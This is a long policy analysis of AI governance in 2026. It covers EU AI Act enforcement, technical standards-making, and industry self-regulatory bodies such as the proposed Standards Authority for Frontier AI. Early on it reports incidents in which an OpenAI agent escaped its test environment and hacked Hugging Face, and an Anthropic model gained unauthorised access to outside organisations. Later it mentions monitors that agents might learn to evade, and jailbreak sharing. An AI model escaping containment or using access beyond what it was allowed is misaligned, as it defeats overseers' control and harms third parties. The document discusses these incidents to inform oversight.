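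Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Global Relay reports in *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* that they went to more than 30 developers and covered security and copyright. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions. Mätzler describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative and thinks it now expects companies to have their documents ready. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. The chairs had asked for a whistleblower channel in their final statement.

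Incidents involving AI agents soon put more pressure on the AI Office. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said developers should "get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (briefing quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October the Commission's executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed that the office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic.

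Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relying on a Euronews report, connects these requests to two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had voluntarily disclosed documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. Both companies faced a formal inquiry even though they had signed the code.

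Legal experts dispute whether the Act applies to the incidents. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. But a company may be testing a model it has not yet placed on the EU market, and much of the Act depends on that step. The code's drafters could not settle this because a code can explain a legal duty but not extend it.

The Commission is still working out its procedures. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules that would normally give it five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. For example, a request sent in the fourth year would extend the period to the ninth. Companies under investigation could see the case file only through outside advisers.

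The European Commission is also still explaining the code. In October 2026 it published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on a single commitment about who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. In the code's first draft, the chairs suggested a board risk committee as an example. In the final text, they asked companies to assign four separate responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The report interprets these terms and adds a detailed checklist, because this was where clarification was most needed.

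Companies had therefore been working with an unclear commitment for more than a year. The chairs could have found some of the confusion earlier by giving several companies the same organisation chart and asking each to mark who held the four responsibilities. But a checklist is easier to revise than the code, and the AI Office can update it with what it learns from the first answers.

### The code on marking AI-generated content

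The EU used the same approach for a second code, which covers Article 50 of the Act. This article requires companies to mark AI-generated content and disclose certain uses of it, such as deepfakes. According to the European Commission's *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), the Commission invited signatures on 10 June 2026 and, as with the first code, offered to focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the code.

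Both developers and deployers can sign this code, including companies that make image generators and businesses that publish the images. The code for general-purpose models commits only the companies that supply them, so it has no commitments for a hospital or bank that uses a model to sign. Marking requires both developers and deployers to act, as the Partnership on AI had already recognised in its synthetic media framework.

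Companies also had more time: 53 days between the invitation and 2 August 2026, when the transparency duties began to apply, compared with a few weeks for the earlier code. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated content* set a deadline of 27 July for appearing on the first public list of signatories, but companies could still sign afterwards. This kind of deadline rewards early signatories with publicity while letting other companies wait to see what their rivals do.

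## Turning practices into technical standards

The EU wrote its code of practice for general-purpose AI models to serve until formal standards were ready. A technical standard takes longer to develop than a code, but companies, buyers and regulators can use it in ways they can't use a code.

An auditor can check a company against a standard and issue a certificate. A hospital buying AI tools can cite the standard in its tender, so every bidder works from the same text. In the EU, a standard can also give a company legal protection. The Commission asks the European standards organisations for a "harmonised" standard and, if it approves the result, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Regulators then presume that a company following the standard meets the legal duties it covers. This "presumption of conformity" gives a company more legal protection than signing the code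 does.

### When a practice is ready

A practice is ready to become a standard when organisations have tried it, two competent people applying the written practice to the same system would reach the same answer, and it will probably stay useful for longer than the standard takes to write. The European Commission listed similar criteria, such as reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices, in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

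It is probably too early for a technical standard to require a particular kind of monitor for AI agents, because companies could be obliged to keep using it after agents had learned to evade it. But definitions and measurements are often ready to standardise before anyone can justify a pass mark. A committee could already standardise a way of measuring monitors, such as counting how many planted violations they catch.

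### From proposal to publication

ISO and IEC work through national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany. Companies and universities send experts to write the text, but the national bodies vote on it. National bodies that have committed to working actively on a committee are its "participating members". The table shows the usual route to a standard, based on the joint procedures of ISO/IEC (2026).

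| Stage | Time allowed | What the text needs to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 12-week ballot, or 8 if the chair shortens it | Two-thirds of participating members voting, and experts from at least four or five of them |
| Working draft | No fixed period | Consensus among the experts |
| Committee draft | 8 to 16 weeks for comments | Consensus, as judged by the chair; if in doubt, a two-thirds vote can be enough |
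| Enquiry draft | 12-week ballot | Two-thirds of participating members voting, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Final draft | 6-week ballot | The same as for the enquiry draft |
| Publication | Up to 6 weeks | Correction of errors |

The two conditions at the enquiry stage apply to different groups of voters. At least two-thirds of the participating members' votes must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes can be negative. Suppose 30 participating members vote, 20 for and 10 against, which just meets the first condition. If six other national bodies also vote for the draft, 10 of the 36 votes (28%) are negative, so it fails. If ten others vote for it, the negative share falls to 25% and it passes.

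The chair has more discretion at the committee stage. Under the ISO/IEC rules, the committee's leaders decide case by case who counts as an important part of the concerned interests. They must try in good faith to resolve sustained opposition but don't have to succeed, and an objector who disagrees with them can appeal.

The ballots, the comment period and publication take 44 weeks at their default lengths. The rules allow up to another 44 weeks for preparing texts between stages, so a project can take 88 weeks, not counting the time spent drafting and debating. ISO and IEC cancel a project that hasn't reached the final ballot within 36 months, though they can grant one extension of up to a year.

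OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, previewed o1 that September, and released GPT-4.5 and o3 by April 2025, about one model every three and a half months. At that pace, a developer would release five or six models in 88 weeks and about ten in 36 months. A standard for testing a particular kind of chatbot could be out of date by the time it was published, but one for keeping test records would probably still be useful.

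CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, follow a similar process: they draft a standard, open it to public enquiry and then hold a "Formal Vote". A draft passes if the members supporting it make up at least 55% of those voting and their countries have at least 65% of the voting countries' combined population. Members must then adopt the standard nationally without changing it, while adopting an ISO standard is optional.

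### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

In December 2023, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for the policies, responsibilities and checks through which an organisation runs its AI work, which it calls an AI management system. The organisation has to assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation can leave some out if it justifies the choice. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified to the standard.

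Before granting a certificate, an outside certification body reads the organisation's documents, interviews staff and samples records. The certificate shows that the organisation has a working procedure for the activities it chose to include, but not that any product passed a particular test.

Suppose a company's procedure requires a manager to review a bias test before release. The test shows that a medical tool misses a disease in 4% of patients in one group and 12% in another. The manager reads the result, records a reason for accepting it and approves the release. An auditor could correctly find that the company followed its procedure. To learn about the 12% miss rate, a hospital therefore needs the product's test results as well as the certificate. It should also check that the certificate covers the team that built the tool.

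The Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for supporting the AI Act's requirement for a quality management system. It found "foundational differences" in the meaning of risk and the purpose of the system. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, normally on an organisation's objectives, so a lost contract can count as a risk. The Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, and is concerned with people's health, safety and fundamental rights. CEN and CENELEC therefore wrote a separate standard, EN 18286. Adam Leon Smith notes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the draft maps the two standards to each other, so a company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 can reuse some of its work.

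### Why the European standards are late

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission first asked it for standards in 2023, before the AI Act was law, and amended the request in 2025. The standards are meant to support the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. These include requirements on data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy.

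In February 2025, Commission officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together. Smith attributes the delay to the complexity of the work, the standards bodies' limited resources, the size and diversity of JTC 21, and requirements in the Act that no existing international standard covered.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced exceptional measures to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. A small group of already active experts would complete six of the most delayed drafts. A draft that did well in the public enquiry could skip the Formal Vote, and the committee would deal with any comments in the next version. CEN and CENELEC said the working groups would still see each draft before the enquiry, which would remain open to everyone.

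These measures save time but weaken consensus. A fault that an organisation finds during the enquiry may stay in the standard until a second edition, while companies rely on the first for legal protection. Limiting the drafting group to active experts also excludes those who couldn't afford to be active.

EN 18286 was the first standard to be completed. The vote closed in June 2026, and CEN and CENELEC published the standard in July, according to their *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. That was more than three years after the Commission's first request. EN 18286 covers only quality management, and standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging are among those meant to follow.

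The high-risk duties had been due to apply from 2 August 2026, but no harmonised standard for them was in effect on that date. FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Implementation Faces Further Delays as August 2026 Deadline Approaches* describes the Commission's November 2025 proposal to start the duties once standards and other support were available, with final dates by which they would apply even without that support. The EU eventually chose fixed dates instead. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, to stand-alone systems in the listed high-risk areas, and from August 2028 to AI built into products such as medical devices. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, notes that the duties for the listed areas are otherwise unchanged.

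Fixed dates are better for reaching agreement, because if the duties had started only when the standards were ready, a company that wanted to avoid them would have gained from every month its experts spent arguing. The delay still rewarded companies that preferred to wait, whether or not they helped cause it, and they may now expect another postponement. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues instead that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the EU gained time but made mostly cosmetic changes.

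Under Article 41 of the Act, the Commission can write "common specifications" where standards are missing or inadequate. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory. The participants in the code of practice had faced a more credible threat that the Commission would write the rules itself.

### Who sits on the committee

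Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, tried to identify JTC 21's members. In its sample, 55% worked for companies or consultancies, 16% were academics and 9% came from civil society. *Big Tech's Influence on EU AI Standards Raises Concerns* quotes the group's researcher Bram Vranken, who called it "deeply problematic" to delegate public policymaking on AI to a private body.

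The Commission instead cites JTC 21's own questionnaire from March 2025, which found that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. The two counts may differ partly because Corporate Europe Observatory grouped consultants with companies, while consultants might describe themselves as independent. Consultants can be paid by AI developers, but outsiders can't check whether they are. The committee's online platform records only which national body appointed each expert, and under the code of conduct, participants are not supposed to reveal one another's identity or affiliation when they use information from meetings.

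Participation is also expensive. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) told a January 2026 event run by CEN and CENELEC (2026) that only "professional" standardisers can afford to take part. ETUC can give a formal opinion on a draft, but said this right has "limited teeth". The 34 national members hold the votes, and ETUC doesn't have enough experts to send one to each. The national members struggle too. When JTC 21 met in Copenhagen in November 2025, about 200 people from 22 European countries registered, according to ETUC (2025), so about a third of the member countries may have had nobody there.

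The EU pays some of the costs. On average it gives €1.37 million a year to ANEC, which represents consumers, €833,000 to the environmental group ECOS and €366,000 to ETUC. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, has received €1.65 million. These sums cover the groups' work on all standards, not just those for AI. If an expert costs €100,000 a year including travel, ETUC's grant would pay for fewer than four.

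CEN and CENELEC reply that JTC 21 has the widest participation of any European work on AI standards. Some of the publicly funded groups also have real influence. Small Business Standards leads the working group that produced EN 18286, ETUC has chaired a task group on inclusiveness since 2023, and ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN and CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. The Commission adds that companies have technical knowledge the work needs and will be the main users of the standards.

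That is a good reason to include companies, but not to hide whom the experts work for. Corporate Europe Observatory asked for rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that such a rule would exclude every developer of AI. A weaker rule would avoid this problem by letting experts keep their seats if they publicly disclosed their employer and, for consultants, their clients.

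On 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration by the Commission. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026) concludes that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them and is working to involve civil society more. Anjinho still encouraged it to press the standards bodies to be more open. In March 2024, the EU's highest court ruled that the public interest justified access to finished harmonised standards (Euronews, 2024). The Commission maintains that the ruling doesn't extend to drafts, minutes or agendas, so people may never learn who asked for a rule, even after it has legal effect.

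### Value questions under technical names

Critics of this process argue that a committee of engineers can settle moral and political questions by treating them as technical ones. For example, a committee might write a standard on bias in hiring software. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for jobs, and 60 in group A and 40 in group B meet the employer's requirements. The software can offer 50 interviews and invites only qualified people.

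| Rule | Invited from A | Invited from B | Share of all applicants invited | Share of qualified applicants invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat qualified people equally | 30 | 20 | 30% and 20% | 50% and 50% |
| Invite equal shares of each group | 25 | 25 | 25% and 25% | 42% and 63% |

The software can't satisfy both rules, because the groups have different shares of qualified applicants. Someone who trusts the employer's requirements may prefer the first rule, while someone who thinks those requirements reflect unequal schooling may prefer the second. A committee that adopts either rule as its "bias metric" has chosen between these views, even if the standard contains only a formula.

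ISO and IEC voting rules can make the value judgments in a technical standard harder to notice. A vote against an enquiry draft doesn't count unless it comes with technical comments. A national body that thinks the chosen metric is unjust therefore has to find a technical fault in it for its vote to count, and the committee may then fix the fault and keep the metric. Anjinho (2025) observed when opening the Ombudsman's inquiry that standards bodies have to make broader discretionary choices as well as technical ones.

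The argument doesn't apply to every standard. Setting a common format for logs involves few moral choices, but deciding how long to keep a log of someone's medical data is a moral choice. In the EU, elected legislators set the basic requirements, the Commission checks whether a standard meets them, and the European Parliament or a member state can object after the standard's reference appears in the Official Journal. These checks should catch a standard that contradicts the law, but they are less useful when the law only requires something "appropriate" and several different standards would satisfy it.

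A committee can also write a procedure for making the choice. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 includes an annex on consulting people about effects on their fundamental rights. However, the draft labels the annex "informative", which means a company could conform to the standard without following it.

For the hiring software, the committee could standardise how to calculate both sets of percentages and require companies to report them. Legislators could then decide which differences are unlawful, perhaps after a deliberative forum had considered the same table. The committee's engineers would still do the work they are best qualified for, and voters would know that legislators were responsible for deciding what is lawful.

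### Faster routes

ISO and IEC have quicker options for subjects that are still changing. A committee can publish a Technical Specification after an 8-week ballot with two-thirds support, and upgrade it to a full standard later. A Publicly Available Specification also has an 8-week ballot but needs only a simple majority, and a committee can use this route to adopt an outside organisation's existing text. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning might use this route. The smaller majority and optional committee stage give opponents less chance to change the text, so it matters more who wrote the original.

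In 2025 the US standards agency, NIST, began piloting "zero drafts" to try to shorten the drafting of standards. NIST publishes an outline, collects comments from anyone, and writes a preliminary text. It gives this text to a standards organisation, which can change it and puts it through the normal process. The first topics were the documentation of datasets and models, and the testing of AI systems. If a zero draft saved nine months of a 36-month project, the standard would still take more than two years. The larger benefit may be that a small charity can comment on an outline without sending someone to committee meetings for years. But the first draft often shapes what people argue about, so NIST also gains influence by choosing the topics and structure.

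In early 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation started an initiative on standards for AI agents. It covers security, and how agents prove their identity and show what their users have authorised them to do. Companies have a commercial reason to adopt common rules here, as they did with internet protocols, because a shop's website needs to recognise agents from many developers. They had no such reason to adopt the documentation practices in the Partnership on AI's ABOUT ML project.

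A group of companies can also write a specification first and take it to ISO afterwards. Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the image-verification company Truepic founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) in February 2021. They published the first version of their specification in January 2022, 11 months later, and subsequently took it to ISO, where it became project 22144. It works as follows:

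1. A camera, editing program or AI generator attaches a record to a file, stating how it made or changed the file.
2. The software calculates a "hash", a short code that would be different if anyone altered the content.
3. It signs the record and the hash with a digital certificate that identifies the company vouching for them.
4. A viewer's software recalculates the hash and checks the signature. If either fails, someone has altered the file or the record.

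The signature shows who vouched for the record, but the record can still be false. Nikon revoked its certificates in 2025 after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign an image the camera had not taken. A missing record doesn't prove anything about an image, because a screenshot of the image doesn't keep the record.

Many companies whose products create images and videos have adopted the specification. Leica and Sony sell cameras that can attach the records, Google's Pixel 10 phone adds them to photos, and OpenAI adds them to images from its generators. The platforms that distribute these images and videos have done much less. In October 2025, *The Washington Post* uploaded a video made with OpenAI's Sora to eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real, in a description that was easy to miss. In a larger audit that year, the publication *Indicator* posted 516 AI-generated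 items on major platforms, which labelled only about 30% of them.

These figures are from 2025, before the EU's rules on marking AI-generated content applied, and platforms may have improved since. But they suggest slow drafting was not the main obstacle. A platform that discards the records loses few users, and a label might make a popular video less popular. ISO's approval would give lawmakers and buyers a text to cite, but platforms would still need a reason to show the labels.

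### Keeping a standard current

A standard that takes three years to write can stay in force for much longer. Every ISO or IEC standard has a "stability date", and users can expect the standard to remain unchanged until then. For a first edition, this date can be at most five years away, enough time for OpenAI to release about 16 models at its 2024–25 pace. The committee then confirms, revises or withdraws the standard, and each confirmation can last up to 12 years. The committee can also start a revision early or choose a shorter period, so a committee on AI could set a stability date two years away.

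Drafters can make a standard easier to revise by separating the parts that will need frequent updates from the rest. The main text might require a developer to test for dangerous cyber capabilities before release, while an annex lists the accepted tests. When newer models make a test obsolete, the committee can amend the annex without reopening the main text for comment. The amendment still has to go through the normal stages, and ISO and IEC require a new edition after two amendments. For a list that changes every few months, the committee can instead ask for a maintenance agency, a small body with delegated authority to update it. The agency could weaken the standard by replacing a hard test with an easy one, so it should publish its reasons for each change and its members' employers.

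ISO and IEC withdraw a Publicly Available Specification after at most six years unless the committee converts it into another kind of document. This limit puts the burden on people who want to keep a rule, which is useful when experts have agreed on a practice before anyone has shown that it works. But a company that dislikes a rule can delay its replacement until the rule expires. The committee could prevent this by keeping the old text in force for a limited time, such as a year, if a replacement has already reached the enquiry stage.

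A calendar date is also a poor guide to when an AI standard stops working. The standard for measuring monitors could require a review whenever the share of planted violations caught falls below 80%, even if the stability date is years away. If companies reported their results, the committee would learn about the problem without waiting for an incident.

Revising a standard creates a further problem when a law relies on it. The European Commission has to assess a new edition before following it gives companies a presumption of conformity with the law, and until then they may have a legal reason to keep following the old one. A hospital that cites a standard in a contract should therefore name the edition and say how soon its supplier must adopt the next one.

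## Setting up an industry body to write and enforce rules

A self-regulatory organisation, which an industry runs or funds itself, can visit developers to check that they run required tests on their models, and can punish those that don't. A standards committee can specify the tests but doesn't enforce them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a self-regulatory organisation for frontier AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees more than 3,000 brokerage firms in the United States.

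### Why brokers obey FINRA

Brokers pay the costs of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) and hold seats on its board, but FINRA can bar a broker from the industry. Its power comes from the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which Congress extended to associations of brokers in 1938. Under that law, a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises FINRA.

| What a self-regulatory organisation needs | What the law gives FINRA |
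|---|---|
| Membership rules | A broker that deals with the public must join a registered association, which in practice means FINRA |
| A rulebook | FINRA drafts the rules, but the SEC publishes proposed changes for comment and must approve most of them |
| Inspection | FINRA must have the capacity to enforce its rules, and its examiners can demand records and testimony |
| Penalties | FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm and bar individuals, after a fair procedure |
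| Independent governance | Members must have fair representation, and the board must include someone who speaks for investors and has no tie to a broker |
| An outside authority | The SEC can overturn penalties, change rules and withdraw FINRA's registration |

The law sets only a low minimum for outside representation on FINRA's board, but FINRA's own by-laws require governors from outside the industry to outnumber those from inside it.

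Compulsory membership makes an industry body's penalties effective. A company expelled from a trade association can carry on as before, but a brokerage expelled from FINRA can no longer do business with the public. Courts therefore require government review of expulsions. In 2024, a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling a firm called Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the case.

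Legal powers don't guarantee good inspections. FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without discovering his fraud, and the SEC missed it too.

### A chemical industry programme without penalties

The American chemical industry tried self-regulation without a law like this behind it. In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Four years later the industry's main US trade association launched Responsible Care, which committed every member to a set of principles and to codes on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. Companies assessed their own progress. In the early years the association did not require outside inspections or publicly punish companies that fell behind.

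Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme's results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed members and non-members from 1987 to 1996, using a federal database in which factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared every factory with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies whose factories polluted more than similar ones were more likely to join. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members.

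The companies were not assigned to the programme at random, so something else about the members may explain their slower progress. But Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) later used different methods and estimated that plants owned by members released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than similar plants owned by non-members.

Adding penalties would not have been enough, because companies could have avoided them by not joining. Suppose membership earns a company $3 million a year in goodwill, and following the rules would cost it $5 million. If nobody inspects, the company joins, ignores the rules and keeps the $3 million. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, and the association expels them and fines them $4 million, a company that cheats has an even chance of gaining $3 million or losing $4 million, an average loss of $500,000. Following the rules would lose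 it $2 million, so it does best by staying out.

If the law requires membership for business worth $20 million a year, the same company gains $15 million by joining and following the rules. It would gain only $8 million on average by cheating, because it has an even chance of keeping the $20 million or being expelled and fined. A voluntary body with strict penalties can therefore drive away the companies that most need restraining, unless staying outside is expensive.

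### Why nuclear operators let rivals inspect them

Nuclear operators found another way to make it expensive for a company to stay out of their industry body. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, American operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every US company running a commercial reactor joined.

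INPO's teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, visit each plant about every two years. They watch people work, compare what they see with INPO's standards and give the plant a grade. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's study of INPO, describes how chief executives learned one another's grades at a private annual meeting. A bad grade embarrassed a plant's chief executive in front of the peers whose opinions mattered most to them.

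Reactor owners faced financial pressure as well as embarrassment. The industry's mutual insurer took INPO's grades into account when it set premiums. Federal law also gave each company a direct financial reason to worry about other companies' mistakes. If damage from one accident exceeds the responsible owner's insurance, all reactor owners have to contribute, and the contribution can now exceed $150 million per reactor.

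INPO also relied on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can close a plant. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, INPO had criticised the management for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after finding that operators had slept on duty. INPO's president then wrote to the owner's board blaming its top managers, and the chairman and president soon left. The owner acted on INPO's criticism only after the NRC had shut its reactors.

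American reactors produced less than 60% of their maximum output in 1980 and have produced around 90% since the early 2000s, with far fewer emergency shutdowns. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) probably deserves some of the credit, but tighter federal rules and changes of ownership also contributed. Outsiders can't easily check INPO's contribution because it keeps its plant reports confidential. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to withhold such reports from a campaign group.

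### What AI developers share with these industries

AI developers resemble the nuclear operators in some ways and the chemical companies in others.

| Condition | Nuclear operators | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| One company's accident hurts all | Yes, through public fear and the shared insurance | Partly: escapes by AI agents in 2026 alarmed people about the whole industry, but no law makes rivals share the bill |
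| Members can share secrets safely | Largely: in INPO's early years most sold power in separate regions | No: they compete for the same customers and staff |
| Inspectors know what good practice looks like | Mostly, after decades of running similar reactors | Only in part, since monitoring and evaluation are still changing quickly |
| A regulator can stop a careless company | The NRC can close a plant | The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model, but US developers don't need a federal licence |
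| Someone else can refuse to deal with it | Insurers | Insurers, cloud companies and large buyers could, but have no common practice of doing so |

The second row is the hardest to change. A nuclear engineer from Georgia could inspect a plant in Illinois without learning anything that would help their employer take its customers. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic would see research that OpenAI could copy, so an AI body needs its own inspectors or independent auditors. The last row is easier to change because cloud companies and large buyers could make membership a condition of their contracts, although competition law limits how far they can coordinate on this.

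### The Frontier Model Forum

The industry already has a body with some of these functions, the Frontier Model Forum. Its founders, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced it in July 2023. Google's announcement, *Frontier Model Forum*, lists advancing technical evaluations and building a public library of solutions among the forum's aims. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

According to Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, a company that wants to join must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, publicly acknowledge that these models pose risks, provide evidence of safety reviews that could delay or suspend a release, and help fund the forum for at least three years. These criteria keep out companies that deny the risks, but they require only evidence that a review *could* delay a release, and they don't provide for regular inspections or fines.

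Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists 18 issue briefs, five technical reports and a research update published between October 2023 and July 2026, on subjects such as red teaming, third-party assessments and the security of AI agents. These documents are useful to a company that wants to improve, but companies are free to ignore them.

The Frontier Model Forum's most unusual achievement is an agreement of March 2025 under which members share information about weaknesses in models, threats from people trying to break into or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). A company that learns of a new jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, can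 therefore warn its rivals before someone uses it against their models. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved their safeguards as a result. It gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how many attacks the exchange prevented or whether some members contribute less than others.

The forum distinguishes this exchange from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority after a defined event. It warns that companies will share less with one another if doing so triggers a legal duty to report. That is a real danger, but the forum's members are also the companies that would have to report. Regulators should therefore check which events would go unreported under the narrow definitions that the forum recommends writing with those companies' input.

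Its newest project could help with comparisons between companies. Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents a common scale for rating jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. Assessors score how much capability a jailbreak adds, how wide a range of tasks it covers, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The forum is taking public comments until 21 December 2026 and will test whether different assessors reach similar ratings, which would be one sign that the practice is ready to become a standard. Five of the forum's six members, all except Meta, supplied statements of support.

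### Hassabis's proposal

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a body with more power than the forum. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* suggests that the United States establish a standards body under federal oversight, modelled on FINRA. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Industry would provide most of the funding, because testing needs expensive computing power and staff whom companies also want to hire.

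1. The body would choose a set of benchmarks and set thresholds on them. A model that met the thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", whatever its country of origin and whether it was open or closed. Other models would be exempt.
2. Developers would voluntarily share frontier models for review up to 30 days before release.
3. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception.
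4. It would update the tests perhaps every quarter, and eventually write secret ones so that developers couldn't train their models to pass.
5. Once the procedure had proved itself, a model would have to pass it before its developer could deploy it in the US market.

The fifth step would give the body the kind of force FINRA has. The other steps leave loopholes. "Up to 30 days" sets no minimum, so a developer that handed over a model two days before release could say it had complied. Also, if the body raises the thresholds as the best models improve, a model that counted as dangerous enough to test in 2026 could be exempt in 2028, even though it would be just as useful to an attacker. The body could avoid this by using a fixed threshold for each dangerous ability and a separate, moving one for general capability.

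Much of the industry liked the idea. Peers' *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* lists OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella among the supporters. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei all wanted outsiders to examine frontier models before release and the United States to set the terms. It added that cybersecurity fears had already led the government to improvise reviews of models from Anthropic and OpenAI that summer.

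### From a federal plan to a private one

For a few weeks the government seemed likely to provide the outside authority. The White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, reports, citing The Information, that the order stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it publicly. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says the order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Both accounts may be true, since Zuckerberg reportedly also advised President Trump against a standards body. Huang called the warnings themselves "irresponsible" and without scientific grounds, according to AFP.

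李 reports that the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies had already begun talks before Amodei publicly called for coordination on 12 September.

On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they planned to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would:

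- support third-party testing of models before deployment
- write rules for reporting safety and security incidents
- turn developers' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices
- set qualifications for independent auditors

Accrediting auditors could be the body's most important job in the short term, because companies have promised outside audits without agreeing on who is competent to carry them out. But the same companies would pay the auditors and help decide which ones are accredited. An auditor whose findings embarrassed a founding company might fear losing its accreditation as well as its contract, so a panel without company members should decide on accreditation.

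金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) says the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming chief executive. Krishnan was a White House adviser on AI until June 2026 and before that a partner at the venture capital firm a16z. Others under discussion for leading positions included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser. Beth Barnes of METR and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, were possible scientific advisers. The working group had not yet contacted everyone on its list.

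By early December 2026 there was no public report that the Standards Authority had launched.

### What the founders haven't settled

The reports describe the rules the Standards Authority would write but not what would happen to a company that broke them. No regulator would oversee it as the SEC oversees FINRA, and no law would require companies to join. Unless something else took the place of the regulator and the law, such as buyers or insurers that insist on membership, the Authority would resemble Responsible Care more than FINRA.

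Membership is also undecided. The Standards Authority would decide which models need evaluation, but Meta and many open-weight developers are not expected to be in the first round. If their models later reach the threshold, the standards might apply to them. The founders would then be asking Meta to accept rules it had no part in writing, from a body it had opposed. Meta would be more likely to accept the rules if open-weight developers helped write the first version, as Hassabis's proposed seats for open-source representatives would have allowed.

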